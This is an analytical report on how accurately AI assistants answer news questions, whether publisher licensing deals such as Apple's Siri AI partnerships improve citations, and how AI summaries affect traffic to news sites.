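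The wording of the questions may have made Gemini look worse. Each one began with a request to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible, which most people probably don't include when they ask for news. Gemini often responded by writing "according to CBC News" or something similar without linking to CBC.

The graders also worked for organisations that want AI companies to treat their journalism better. Hiding the assistants' names kept graders from favouring one, but not from grading all four harshly. The share of answers with a significant problem ranged from 26 per cent at one broadcaster to 67 per cent at another, which could reflect differences in strictness as well as language. The study included no human-written answers, so we can't tell how journalists' answers would have scored. The report includes no replies from the four companies, though Reuters asked them for comment,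 according to The News International's *AI assistants distort news in nearly half their responses, EBU–BBC study finds*.

The BBC had run a similar test in December 2024. By mid-2025, the share of answers to its questions with a significant problem had fallen from 51 to 37 per cent, and the share with a significant accuracy problem from 31 to 25 per cent. The BBC mostly used paid versions the first time and free ones the second, which makes the improvement more impressive. But it had to choose the second set of questions further in advance, so they probably included fewer fast-moving stories, which assistants handle less well.

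In a narrower test in February 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism, a partner of Columbia Journalism Review (CJR), gave eight AI search tools passages from 200 articles, ten from each of 20 publishers, and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The researchers chose passages for which a Google search returned the original article in the first three results. According to CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, the tools answered more than 60 per cent of the 1,600 queries incorrectly. Perplexity got 37 per cent wrong and xAI's Grok 3 got 94 per cent wrong. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of the 200 articles and never declined to answer. Gemini gave only one completely correct response.

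Few readers would ask an assistant to identify a passage, and the researchers ran each query only once, although a tool can answer the same question differently each time. But each query had one correct answer, so grading required much less judgment than in the BBC/EBU study. OpenAI responded that it helps users find good journalism through clear links and attribution, and had worked with partners to make citations more accurate. Microsoft said it respects publishers' instructions to crawlers. Neither company addressed the specific findings.

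### What the 2026 tests found

In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six chatbots over 14 days in February 2026. Every day, they used a language model to write 150 multiple-choice questions from newly published BBC articles in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. Each question had five options and asked for a detail such as a place, a date or a number. The chatbots could search the web.

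Multiple choice makes the task easier because a chatbot can rule out unlikely options. When the researchers asked one day's questions both with and without the options, the chatbots got 87 per cent right with them and about 71 per cent without them, so their error rate more than doubled.

*NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) tested four models with web search, using the versions available on 10 May 2026. The researchers gave them 3,135 prompts on politics and current events and graded the answers, which the models wrote in their own words. Software split each answer into separate factual claims and checked them, using the web where necessary. The table compares the results with those of the BBC/EBU study and the February test. Higher figures are better in the middle column and worse in the other two.

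| Assistant | Answers with a significant problem, mid-2025 | Multiple-choice questions answered correctly, February 2026 | Answers with at least one false claim, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 36% | 85.0% (GPT-5); 69.0% (GPT-4o mini) | 8.9% (GPT-5.5) |
| Gemini | 76% | 95.6% (3 Flash); 93.7% (3 Pro) | 24.6% (3.1 Pro) |
| Claude | Not tested | 90.4% (4.5 Sonnet) | 41.1% (Opus 4.7) |
| Grok | Not tested | 95.0% (Grok 4) | 42.9% (Grok 4.3) |
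| Copilot | 37% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Perplexity | 30% | Not tested | Not tested |

OpenAI's models came last in the February test, but its newer model came first by a wide margin in May. OpenAI may have improved its model between the tests, but the methods could also have affected the rankings. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the questions for the February test, which may have given it a small advantage. In the May test, the software that checked the claims ran on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 was also one of the models tested, and if it misread a source when writing an answer, it might have misread it again when checking that answer.

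Wilde and colleagues also had human experts check a sample of claims, and the experts often disagreed. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, their agreement was 0.39, compared with 0.72 on whether answers were politically neutral. Much of the disagreement was about how strict to be. For example, experts could reasonably differ on how much evidence is needed for the claim that "most states" openly criticise the structure of the UN Security Council. The software was stricter than the experts and rejected some claims that they accepted. When a senior fact-checker reviewed more than 200 of these cases, 60 per cent were false or open to doubt. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but strict grading alone is unlikely to explain the large gap between 8.9 and 41.1 per cent.

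Longer answers also have more chances to include an error. The average Grok answer made 19 claims and the average Gemini answer made 11 or 12. Only 3.6 per cent of the claims in a typical Grok answer were false, but 43 per cent of Grok's answers contained at least one false claim. Siri AI could reduce its share of answers with a false claim just by giving shorter answers.

AI models can also be less accurate when a question contains a false detail. Suzgun and colleagues changed a detail in some questions to make it false. One question, for example, asked about the six survivors of an avalanche when the article had described the nine people who died. Four models that had scored 88 to 96 per cent on the ordinary questions scored between 19 and 70 per cent on these. GPT-5 accepted the false detail 64 per cent of the time. The researchers used only 100 of these questions per model, all in English,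 and designed them to mislead, so the scores don't show how often assistants fail in everyday use.

Assistants did better with well-known falsehoods. In August 2026, the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, put 30 questions based on Chinese, Iranian and Russian propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). The chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods and did better than the search engines, while AI summaries above search results did worse (Huo, 2026, *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*). Journalists had probably already debunked many of these stories, so a chatbot could find the correction by searching, but no published correction will exist for a detail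 that one user has misremembered.

To test how much answers change from day to day, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions daily for ten weeks and graded the answers to 22 of the questions by hand. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports reliable answers to many of the questions, but also finds that chatbots sometimes gave old rules or figures as current. Several gave one rule for the whole United Kingdom when England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland have different rules.

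### Three kinds of failure, and what a deal could do about them

An assistant can find the wrong page, misreport what the right one says, or link to a page that doesn't support its answer. A deal with a publisher could help most with the first problem.

Suzgun and colleagues sorted the 1,497 errors in their test by cause, and about 72 per cent came from the search. In 39 per cent of the errors, the chatbot had failed to find suitable material, and in another 33 per cent it had used an article on the right subject that gave different details. In the BBC/EBU study, Copilot claimed that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford and cited a BBC article from 2006. When asked who had won Portugal's elections, it gave the 2024 result, although the country had voted again a month before the question.

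That share may be too high for ordinary questions, because answers counted as correct only if they matched a particular BBC article. For example, a BBC Hindi article reported that Indians make up 7 per cent of the world's merchant sailors, while English-language sources say 10 to 12 per cent. A chatbot that gave the higher figure was marked wrong, but a user who wanted a rough idea might have been satisfied.

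A direct feed could deliver articles faster, provide access to closed pages, and show when each article was published and whether the publisher has since corrected it. If 100 errors had the same mix of causes as in the February test, and a feed prevented half of those due to search, 64 would remain. The gain would be smaller for subjects the partners don't cover.

Permission to use a publisher's pages does not by itself make an AI assistant's answers accurate. Many broadcasters in the BBC/EBU study normally block AI assistants, but they lifted the blocks while they collected the answers. A fifth of the answers still had a significant accuracy problem. A feed might have worked better, because the assistants' crawlers may not have had time to collect the unblocked pages.

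AI systems sometimes use the right page but misstate its contents. Gemini wrote that American tariffs on Canada and Mexico applied to certain goods, including "fentanyl-related items". The White House page it cited described the tariffs as a punishment for failing to stop fentanyl trafficking. Perplexity quoted a union leader as complaining of "drastic pay reductions", but the BBC article it cited had "savage pay cuts". Apple's false notification headlines were the same kind of error.

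Suzgun and colleagues attribute only 3.3 per cent of errors to misreading a correct source. The share rises to about 19 per cent if we add cases in which the chatbot overrode its evidence, confused dates, dropped a word such as "proposed", or attached a fact to the wrong person. The chatbots chose from five options, which gave them little opportunity to distort information, so the share may be higher for an assistant that writes full answers.

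*AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers* (2026), an audit of three web browsers with built-in AI, comes closer to measuring this problem alone, because the user had already opened the article and the software only had to summarise it. The article fully supported 82.8 per cent of the sentences in the summaries. The other 17.2 per cent, about one in six, contradicted the article or went beyond it, so they were not all necessarily false. The audit describes this result as better than earlier manual studies had suggested.

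A deal would do little about this unless the contract required the AI company to reproduce quotations exactly or correct errors the publisher reports. Apple has not announced such terms.

**Some AI answers link to pages that don't support their claims.** When the Swiss broadcaster SRF asked what China exports, ChatGPT gave many figures that were in neither of its two sources. Perplexity's answer about the Gulf of Mexico listed nine articles from the Belgian broadcaster VRT, including one about a mumps outbreak in 2012. In the Tow Center's test, 154 of Grok 3's 200 answers linked to error pages.

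The 2026 studies provide less evidence on this problem. Suzgun and colleagues found that each chatbot included at least one link in 85 to 98 per cent of its responses, but chatbots that linked more often were not significantly more accurate. Wilde and colleagues rated how credible the cited sources were, but not whether they supported the claims. Claude cited the most credible sources on their scale, but 41 per cent of its answers contained a false claim. ChatGPT's answers were much more accurate, though its sources were less credible. Four models are too few to establish a general rule, but these results show that citing respected outlets, as Apple plans to do, does not guarantee accuracy.

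A publisher can send the correct web address with each article, so the assistant doesn't need to generate one. The address also identifies the original when other sites carry copies. A toolkit that accompanies the BBC/EBU report lists wrong attribution of syndicated articles as a separate type of error, and Nieman Lab saw Siri AI link to a partner's article on Yahoo News. Even with a licence, the software must still match each sentence to the right article.

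### Whether licensed outlets get more citations, or better ones

The Tow Center's test included publishers with and without deals. Time had agreements with OpenAI and Perplexity, and its articles were among those the tools identified most accurately. Hearst had a deal with OpenAI that covered the San Francisco Chronicle, but ChatGPT identified only one of the newspaper's ten passages and gave no link for it. Perplexity Pro, the paid version of Perplexity, cited copies of Texas Tribune articles on other sites for three of ten passages, although the Tribune was a partner. The free version identified all ten passages from National Geographic, which had no deal with Perplexity and blocked its crawler.

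The test used only ten passages per publisher, so a single outlet's score is weak evidence. The researchers concluded only that deals gave "no guarantee" of accurate citation, not that deals have no effect. Mark Howard, Time's chief operating officer, said OpenAI and Perplexity intended to present partners' work accurately, but they did not promise to be right every time. The test is also nearly two years old. Hearst is now also an Apple partner, so a repeat of the test on its newspapers could include Siri AI.

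There is better evidence that access affects how often an outlet appears. The Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a British think tank, ran 100 news queries in October and November 2025 and examined more than 2,500 links from four AI tools. City AM's *BBC left out of ChatGPT AI news sources* reports that ChatGPT and Gemini never cited the BBC, which tries to block AI companies, and that The Guardian, which has a licensing deal with OpenAI, appeared in 58 per cent of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI responded that it works with British publishers, draws on a broad range of sources and respects the BBC's decision to block it.

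But we can't tell from this comparison whether the deal or the block made the difference. IPPR's *Revealed* reported that the Guardian also appeared in 53 per cent of Gemini's answers, although Google's programme to pay publishers for appearing in Gemini began only in December, after the test. The Guardian may have had other agreements with Google. Its website is also free to read, which could explain much of its success on both assistants. The BBC's absence is easier to explain, because an assistant that obeys a block can't access BBC pages to cite them.

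Blocking crawlers doesn't always keep a publisher out of AI answers. *AI answers cite ‘narrow range’ of top newsbrands* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that Perplexity cited the BBC in 36 per cent of its answers even though the BBC blocks Perplexity's crawlers. Google's AI Overviews used the BBC in 52.5 per cent of answers, but the BBC was missing from Gemini. This may be because publishers have to let in Google's search crawler to appear in ordinary Google results.

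Suzgun and colleagues saw a similar pattern in February 2026, even though every question came from a BBC article. Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5 per cent of its responses, GPT-5 in 0.2 per cent and Claude in none. The researchers suggest that Grok may have been less careful about publishers' restrictions. GPT-5 and Claude still answered 85 and 90 per cent of the questions correctly, so they must have found most of the facts elsewhere or worked them out. Losing access to one publisher may therefore make little difference to the accuracy of the answers users get, but it means that other sites get the links instead of that publisher.

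Neither the Tow Center nor IPPR compared the same outlet before and after a deal. That would be the most useful comparison, because AI companies tend to make deals with large, well-known publishers, whose articles are easier to find anyway. The available evidence suggests that a deal can put a publisher that had blocked an assistant back into that assistant's answers, but it does not show that assistants represent licensed articles more accurately than others.

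### Which outlets users hear from

In IPPR's test, an average of 34 per cent of each tool's links to news sites went to a single outlet, which had about four times as many links as the next. The Guardian received 37 per cent of these links on Gemini and 27 per cent on ChatGPT. Someone who reads only The Guardian gets an even narrower selection but has chosen it, whereas someone who asks an assistant may not realise that it keeps linking to the same newspaper. IPPR's *AI's got news for you* calls such selections "invisible editorial choices".

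Digital Watch's *AI news needs ‘nutrition labels’, UK think tank says* reports that IPPR has proposed "nutrition labels" for AI news and fears that reliance on licensed outlets could push aside local and smaller publishers. This concern is reasonable, but the test doesn't show how many links smaller publishers would get without deals. Google has favoured well-known sites for years without paying them for each answer. IPPR also warns that an assistant's choice of sources can change overnight, so a publisher may lose its place without changing anything itself.

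If Apple pays partners by use, this concentration would affect their income. Suppose Siri AI's links to partners were as uneven as the links in IPPR's test, and Apple divided $100 million according to links. The leading partner would get about $34 million and the next about $8.5 million, leaving $57.5 million for all the others. Siri AI's list of partners is longer than most, but its answers may not draw on all of them.

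Language also affects which outlets chatbots cite. Nine of the ten sites they cited most often in the February test publish mainly in English, according to Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI*, although five of the six BBC services in the test publish in other languages. For Hindi questions, the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more than any Hindi news site, and their accuracy was 79 per cent, compared with 89 to 91 per cent for the other services. The researchers sent all the questions from the United States, which may have returned more English pages than a user in India would get.

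*AI News Audit* (Bridgman and Owen, 2026) examined how ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok use Canadian journalism. Bridgman and Owen point out that the sources in an answer help determine which news organisations get readers, credit and money. Apple's deals with English-language Canadian publishers could give French-speaking users in Quebec more reporting translated from English, even on subjects that local outlets cover better.

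### How far the results apply to Siri AI

None of the tests in the table included Siri AI, and all of them took place before its public release in September 2026. Google helped Apple build its models, but Gemini's results vary too much between tests to predict how Siri AI would perform. In 2025, journalists found far more sourcing problems in Gemini's answers than in any other assistant's, but a newer version of Gemini had the highest accuracy in February 2026.

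The search system is an even bigger obstacle. When Suzgun and colleagues turned off web search, accuracy on the American and Canadian questions fell by 31 to 46 percentage points, to between 51 and 61 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. Gemini's high scores therefore depend heavily on Google's search, while Siri AI uses Apple's own system, whose crawler reaches less of the web. If that system found worse articles, Siri AI would give worse answers even if Apple's model were as good as Gemini at reading them. Siri AI could give better answers on subjects its partners cover well.

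Siri AI's answers also depend on the instructions Apple gives its model. Suzgun and colleagues told the chatbots to cite their sources, and Wilde and colleagues told them to be concise and to say when they were uncertain. Both teams tested the chatbots through the connections that AI companies provide for software developers, not the apps that most people use. Apple has not published its instructions to Siri AI for news questions, and they could make Siri AI link more or less often than Gemini did in either test.

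The causes of error are more likely to apply to Siri AI than the percentages are. Siri AI also has to search, read and link, so it can fail at any of these steps. Nieman Lab has already found links that led to the wrong stories. If search causes most of Siri AI's errors, as it did for the six chatbots in February, the partnerships could noticeably improve accuracy.

The BBC would be a good place to look for an effect. ChatGPT hardly ever cites it, but Apple now has its permission, so BBC links should appear in Siri AI's answers to questions about British news.

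Siri AI also supports French. In the tests, accuracy on the BBC's French service for Africa was within about two percentage points of accuracy in English, so answers in languages other than English are not necessarily worse. Suzgun and colleagues did not test Japanese, Korean, Portuguese or Spanish.

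## Whether readers go on to the publisher's site

Apple says Siri AI's links let users explore a topic further on the publisher's platform. On comparable services, people rarely follow such links. In March 2025, Americans clicked a source link in about 1 per cent of their visits to Google pages with an AI summary. In 2026, about 0.4 per cent of visits to the largest American news sites came from AI assistants. Apple published no such figures for Siri AI when it announced the deals, and any released since would cover only a few days of the partnerships.

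A publisher loses a visit only if the user would otherwise have gone to its site, so a low click rate does not by itself show a loss. The effect on publishers depends on how many visits the answers send and how many they replace. Browsing records can directly measure the visits sent, but estimating the visits replaced takes an experiment or something close to one.

### Clicks on Google's AI summaries

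The most detailed browsing records come from the Pew Research Center, an American research organisation, which first reported its results in *Google users are less likely to click on links*. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller account. The study followed 900 American adults who had agreed to install tracking software on their devices. They visited Google search pages 91,121 times in March 2025. The researchers repeated the searches in April to see which ones produced an AI Overview above the results, and about 18 per cent did.

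The researchers found that people clicked a search result in 15 per cent of visits to pages without an overview and 8 per cent of visits to pages with one. People clicked a source cited in the overview in 1 per cent of visits. They ended their browsing session after 26 per cent of visits to pages with an overview, compared with 16 per cent of visits to pages without one.

The 1 per cent may be slightly too low, because the researchers counted clicks only on the first three sources in each overview. They also loaded the pages again in April, and Google may have shown something different in March. Random errors of this kind would make pages with and without overviews look more alike, so the real gap could be larger than the measured one. The click rate on overviews doesn't seem to have risen since then. *Google and Bing back one robots.txt rule* (Rijo, 2026) reported 0.9 per cent in October.

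Pew's comparison does not show that summaries caused people to click less. Suppose people click a result after 8 per cent of simple factual searches, such as one for a politician's age, and after 15 per cent of other searches. If Google adds summaries only to the factual searches, pages with summaries will have the lower click rate even if the summaries change nobody's behaviour.

Chapekis and colleagues found that Google's overviews appeared more often for longer searches, those that began with a question word and those with both a noun and a verb. Even without an overview, the odds of a click were about 14 per cent lower for searches phrased as questions. After the researchers used a statistical model to adjust for these features and for differences between people, the odds of a click on a result were still roughly half as high when an overview appeared. They could adjust only for what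 they had measured, however, and they don't claim that overviews caused the difference.

### An experiment that removed the summaries

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, avoided this problem by randomly choosing who would see the summaries. In January 2026 they began recruiting 1,065 Americans, each of whom kept a Chrome extension on a desktop computer for two weeks. For 374 of them, the extension removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the space. Another 396 saw Google as usual. More than 95 per cent of people in these two groups noticed no change to their search pages or weren't sure.

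The extension recorded which searches would have produced an overview, so the researchers could compare the same kind of search in both groups.

| Type of search | Measure | Overviews shown | Overviews hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google produced an overview | Clicks to other sites per search | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Google produced an overview | Searches with no such click | 72% | 54% |
| Google produced no overview | Clicks to other sites per search | 0.63 | 0.66 |
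| Google produced no overview | Searches with no such click | 50% | 47% |

On searches with an overview, the summary reduced clicks by about 38 per cent. Agarwal and Sen later revised this to 39.8 per cent, according to PPC Land. The other searches serve as a check because the extension changed nothing on those pages, and there the two groups behaved almost identically.

In the "overviews shown" column, searches with an overview led to 0.38 clicks each and those without one led to 0.63, a difference of 0.25. Comparing only these two figures would slightly overstate the effect of overviews, which reduced clicks by 0.23 per search in the experiment. Without overviews, the searches that produced them would have led to nearly as many clicks as the others in this sample, so the choice of searches explains little of the difference.

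Pew's results are consistent with this. People clicked a result or a cited source in 9 per cent of visits with an overview and 15 per cent of visits without one, a relative difference of about 40 per cent. Pew's click rates are far lower than the experiment's. Pew counted only the next page a person opened after each visit to a search page, while Agarwal and Sen counted all clicks from a search and recruited only active desktop users.

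Overviews appeared on about 42 per cent of searches in the experiment. If they had no effect on the rest, they reduced clicks from all searches by about 16 per cent. People did not make up for this by searching more. In an article about the revised results, Agarwal and Sen report that people who clicked stayed on the sites for about as long whether or not Google had shown them overviews. This contradicts Google's claim that overviews send publishers better visits. People whose overviews were removed rated their searches as highly as people who still saw them.

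When the summary appeared at the top of the page, as it did in more than 80 per cent of cases, people made 0.32 clicks per search, compared with 0.60 when the extension hid it. When it appeared lower down, hiding it made no difference. Google chose the positions, so the searches may have differed in other ways too, but the result fits the idea that people stop once they have read an answer, and Siri AI always puts the answer first.

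The experiment covered clicks to all kinds of websites, not just news sites. It also provides little evidence about breaking news, because Google largely keeps overviews off searches for the latest events. Siri AI does answer questions about those events, so it may replace visits that Google's overviews have not affected.

### The rollout as a natural experiment

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, found a much smaller effect on Wikipedia. Google turned on overviews in the United States in May 2024, and later in the European countries where most readers of the German and French editions live. The researchers tracked visits from search engines between December 2023 and December 2024 to each version of about 500,000 articles that exist in both English and German, and a similar number in English and French.

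Visits fell in all three languages. The German and French figures show roughly what would have happened to English Wikipedia without overviews, and the additional fall in English is the estimated effect. Visits to English articles fell by 5.45 per cent relative to German and by 4.82 per cent relative to French, or about 100 million visits a month. Unlike random assignment, this method relies on the assumption that nothing else affected English readers differently after May 2024.

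The 5 and 38 per cent figures are closer than they look, because Agarwal and Sen's 38 per cent applies only to searches with an overview, while the Wikipedia figure covers all search visits, including those from countries without overviews. About 40 per cent of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States. If the whole effect fell on American readers, they made about 12 to 14 per cent fewer visits, close to the 16 per cent for all searches in the experiment. The comparison is rough because Google extended overviews to other countries during 2024 and kept changing which searches produced them.

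Some sites may gain from AI answers. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite research in which Reddit communities received more comments after people saw AI Overviews, which often link to Reddit. They also cite studies of older news services that mainly showed headlines and links. When Google News dropped Associated Press stories, for example, other publishers' traffic fell, which suggests that the service had been helping people find things to read. An AI answer may send fewer readers to publishers than a headline does, because it can give them enough of the story.

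### What has happened to news traffic

American visits to about 100 top news sites fell by 30 per cent, from roughly 68 million in November 2024 to 47.6 million in August 2026, according to data from the web analytics company Similarweb in Flynn and Fischer (2026), *Link economy breaks as AI reshapes web traffic*. Flynn and Fischer write for Axios, which is one of Apple's partners, and they connect the decline to the spread of AI answers. But the US held a presidential election in November 2024, so some decline was likely anyway.

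Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Axios says AI is breaking the link economy*, reports more Similarweb figures, for the 50 largest American news sites. Their total traffic had fallen by 37 per cent since July 2024, and their visits from ordinary search results by 42 per cent. Abu-Fadel cautions that such data can't explain why each visit disappeared. July 2024 was also an unusually busy month for news, with an attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and Joe Biden's withdrawal from the election.

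Part of the decline in visits began before AI summaries. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) reports that news sites were already losing direct visits, from people who type in the address or use a bookmark, before May 2024, while visits from search were broadly stable. Both fell after Google introduced AI overviews that month. Google also changed its search rankings in August 2024, so the effect of the summaries is harder to isolate. Search summaries don't divert people who go directly to a newspaper's homepage, but people who stopped doing so may have turned to other AI tools, social media or video.

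The analytics company Chartbeat, which measures traffic for publishers, reports in *Pageviews are down, but AI’s impact is complicated* that page views from Google Search fell by 34 per cent between December 2024 and December 2025. Chartbeat's figure for total page views fell by only 6 per cent from 2024 to 2025, according to the trade publication Search Engine Land, because more people arrived directly, through messages or from other pages on the same site. Chartbeat's 6 per cent and Similarweb's 30 per cent don't necessarily conflict, because the two companies cover different sites and periods.

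Small publishers have lost the largest share of their search traffic. According to Chartbeat figures in Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026), visits from search fell over two years by 60 per cent for sites with 1,000 to 10,000 daily page views, 47 per cent for medium-sized sites and 22 per cent for large ones. The smallest sites are also the least likely to receive money from Apple.

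### How many visits AI assistants send

AI assistants have replaced very little of the lost search traffic. Abu-Fadel's figure of 0.4 per cent of visits is an average for the top 50 American news sites. TollBit (2026), a marketplace where publishers can charge AI companies for access, reported that AI applications made up 0.12 per cent of referrals at the end of 2025, compared with 80.5 per cent for Google. Companies that measure traffic may miss some visits from AI, because apps don't always send websites a record of where a visitor came from. Even if they missed half, AI's share of visits to the top 50 sites would be under 1 per cent.

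AI referrals to websites are growing. Referrals from ChatGPT rose by more than 200 per cent during 2025, according to Chartbeat. In the second quarter of 2026, ChatGPT users clicked through to websites 17 per cent more, according to data from the security company DataDome reported by Digiday. If AI visits grew by 17 per cent every quarter for a year and other traffic stayed the same, a site that gets 0.4 per cent of its visits from AI would see that share reach about 0.75 per cent. In November, *Report Puts AI At 76B Monthly Sessions, Drops Search Engine Comparison* (Southern, 2026) again found that AI referrals were growing but still a small share of traffic.

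TollBit's data show a higher click-through rate from AI tools for publishers with licensing deals than for those without, but both rates fell during 2025. Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* reports that the rate for sites with deals fell from 8.8 per cent in the first quarter to 1.33 per cent in the fourth. For publishers without deals, TollBit reports a fall from 0.8 per cent in the second quarter to 0.27 per cent in the fourth.

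At the end of the year, sites with deals still had about five times the click-through rate of the others. The deals could explain this, if assistants gave partners more prominent links. Publishers with deals could also be better known, and people may be more willing to tap on a name they know. Either way, Apple's partners may still not get much traffic, because the rate for sites with deals fell by 85 per cent within a year. TollBit earns money when AI companies pay for access, so it benefits if publishers conclude they can't rely on visits.

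### What people say they do

Survey results are more encouraging. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), a chapter of its yearly Digital News Report, found that 10 per cent of people in the countries surveyed used AI chatbots for news each week, up from 7 per cent in 2025. Only 1 per cent called AI their main news source. Use was higher among people under 25 (17 per cent) and those with a strong interest in news. Growth came mostly from parts of Asia, Africa, Latin America and southern and eastern Europe, and Press Gazette notes that use was not rising in the United Kingdom or the United States.

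The institute also asked people in 27 countries how often they go on to the original source. Of all respondents, 4 per cent said they always or often did so from AI chatbots, compared with 19 per cent from search engines and 17 per cent from social media. These percentages include people who never use the service for news, so most of the gap exists because few people get news from chatbots. Among those who do, 42 per cent said they always or often click through, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists.

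That is hard to reconcile with the browsing records. If 42 per cent of users followed a link from at least half of their answers, and everyone asked the same number of questions, at least 21 per cent of answers would lead to a click. Pew found that users clicked on a source in Google's overviews 1 per cent of the time, and TollBit recorded similarly low rates for AI tools at the end of 2025.

Some of the difference may be real, because people who choose a chatbot for news are often keen readers, while many of Pew's panel had searched for something else and happened to see a summary. But people also forget what they did, and some give the answer that makes them look careful. The word "often" is vague too, and someone who asks 20 questions a day and opens one link might still say they open links often. The institute warns that self-reported behaviour can be inaccurate. The browsing records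 are better evidence of how many visits a publisher can expect.

In the survey, 51 per cent of chatbot users who follow links said they clicked for more detail, compared with 59 per cent of search users and 60 per cent of social media users. Chatbot users were more likely than the others to want to check the news or find out about the source. If Siri AI's users behave the same way, Apple's aim of giving more accurate answers could conflict with its aim of sending publishers more readers, because people who trust an answer have less reason to check it.

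The Reuters Institute's *Journalism, media, and technology trends and predictions 2026* (2026) surveyed 280 news leaders from 51 countries. On average, they expected search traffic to fall by 43 per cent within three years, and about a fifth expected to lose more than 75 per cent. Only 20 per cent expected substantial income from AI licensing, while 49 per cent expected a minor contribution and 20 per cent expected none. The institute chose participants for their positions, not at random, and their forecasts could be too high or too low.

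### What is different about Siri AI

Siri AI resembles a conversation more than a page of search results, so the closest evidence comes from the third group in Agarwal and Sen's experiment. This group's 295 people had their searches sent to AI Mode, Google's conversational service. Those who stayed with it visited publishers much less than people who used ordinary search. But many removed the extension or found a way around it, so those who remained probably liked AI answers more than most people do. The researchers treat the result as exploratory.

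Siri AI can also answer aloud, and someone listening through AirPods or in a car has no easy link to tap. Listeners could open the source later in the Siri app, but probably few will. But a driver would not have been reading an article anyway, so the spoken answer may replace a radio bulletin or a podcast rather than a visit to a website. The studies of web traffic would not measure that change.

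On a screen, it matters where the link leads. If it opens a homepage, as the links Siri AI gave for Boston did, some readers will give up before they find the story. Users may never tap other links because they need only a brief answer, such as when the polls close, and probably would not have read an article about it before Siri AI existed.

The number of visits publishers lose to Siri AI depends on what its users would have done otherwise. Publishers will lose few visits if it mainly replaces questions to ChatGPT, which sends them little traffic, but they could lose many more if it replaces visits to news apps or searches in Safari, Apple's web browser. In May 2025, Apple's head of services, Eddy Cue, testified that Safari searches had recently fallen for the first time in 22 years and suggested that AI search tools were the likely cause, according to Columbia Journalism Review.

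Publishers could estimate the effect with a method like the one used for Wikipedia, because Siri AI doesn't run on iPhones in the European Union. A British newspaper could compare visits from iPhones in the United Kingdom with visits from iPhones in Ireland, before and after the public release on 14 September. If visits fell by 8 per cent in the United Kingdom and 3 per cent in Ireland, Siri AI might explain the difference of 5 percentage points, provided that nothing else had affected visits in just one of the countries. A big British news story could easily distort the comparison, so the newspaper would need several months of data.

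### What an answer would have to earn

As an illustration with made-up figures, suppose a publisher earns 2 cents from each visit to its site, and its reporting appears in 100 answers. If 30 of the users would have visited the site without those answers, but only one does after reading them, the publisher loses 29 visits. Apple would have to pay it 58 cents to make up for them.

payment needed per answer = value of a visit × (visits replaced − visits sent) ÷ number of answers

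= 2 cents × (30 − 1) ÷ 100 = 0.58 cents

The publisher would therefore need about 0.6 cents per answer to be no worse off. That figure depends heavily on how many visits the answers replace, which nobody has measured for Siri AI. Only that assumption varies in the table.

| Visits replaced by 100 answers | Visits sent | Publisher's loss or gain before payment | Payment needed per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
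| 30 | 1 | Loses 58 cents | 0.58 cents |
| 10 | 1 | Loses 18 cents | 0.18 cents |
| 1 | 1 | None | None |
| 0 | 1 | Gains 2 cents | None |

A publisher whose reporting mostly answers small questions, such as when the polls close, could be near the bottom of the table, while one whose readers used to arrive by searching for explanations of the news could be near the top. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, 100 searches with an overview led to 38 clicks instead of 61, a net loss of 23. At 2 cents each, those clicks would be worth 46 cents, but the loss was spread across many websites.

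If Apple's reported pool is $100 million a year, it could cover about 17 billion uses a year at the break-even rate of 0.58 cents per use. With more uses than that, the payment per use would fall below break-even.

A visit may also be worth more than two cents. Agarwal and Sen argue that payment for each citation leaves out much of what a publisher gains from readers on its own site, where it can sell them subscriptions, learn what interests them and make its name familiar. If one visit in 10,000 led to a subscription worth $100, subscriptions alone would add 1 cent to the average value of a visit. At 3 cents a visit, the publisher in the first row would need 0.87 cents per answer.

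The break-even payment would leave the publisher as well off as if Siri AI didn't answer the question at all. But if the publisher refuses to sign, Siri AI may answer from a competitor's report. The publisher then loses all 30 visits, worth 60 cents, and receives nothing. If it signs, it loses 58 cents and receives whatever Apple pays. Even a payment far below 0.58 cents therefore leaves it better off than refusing, unless it has something that Siri AI can't find elsewhere.
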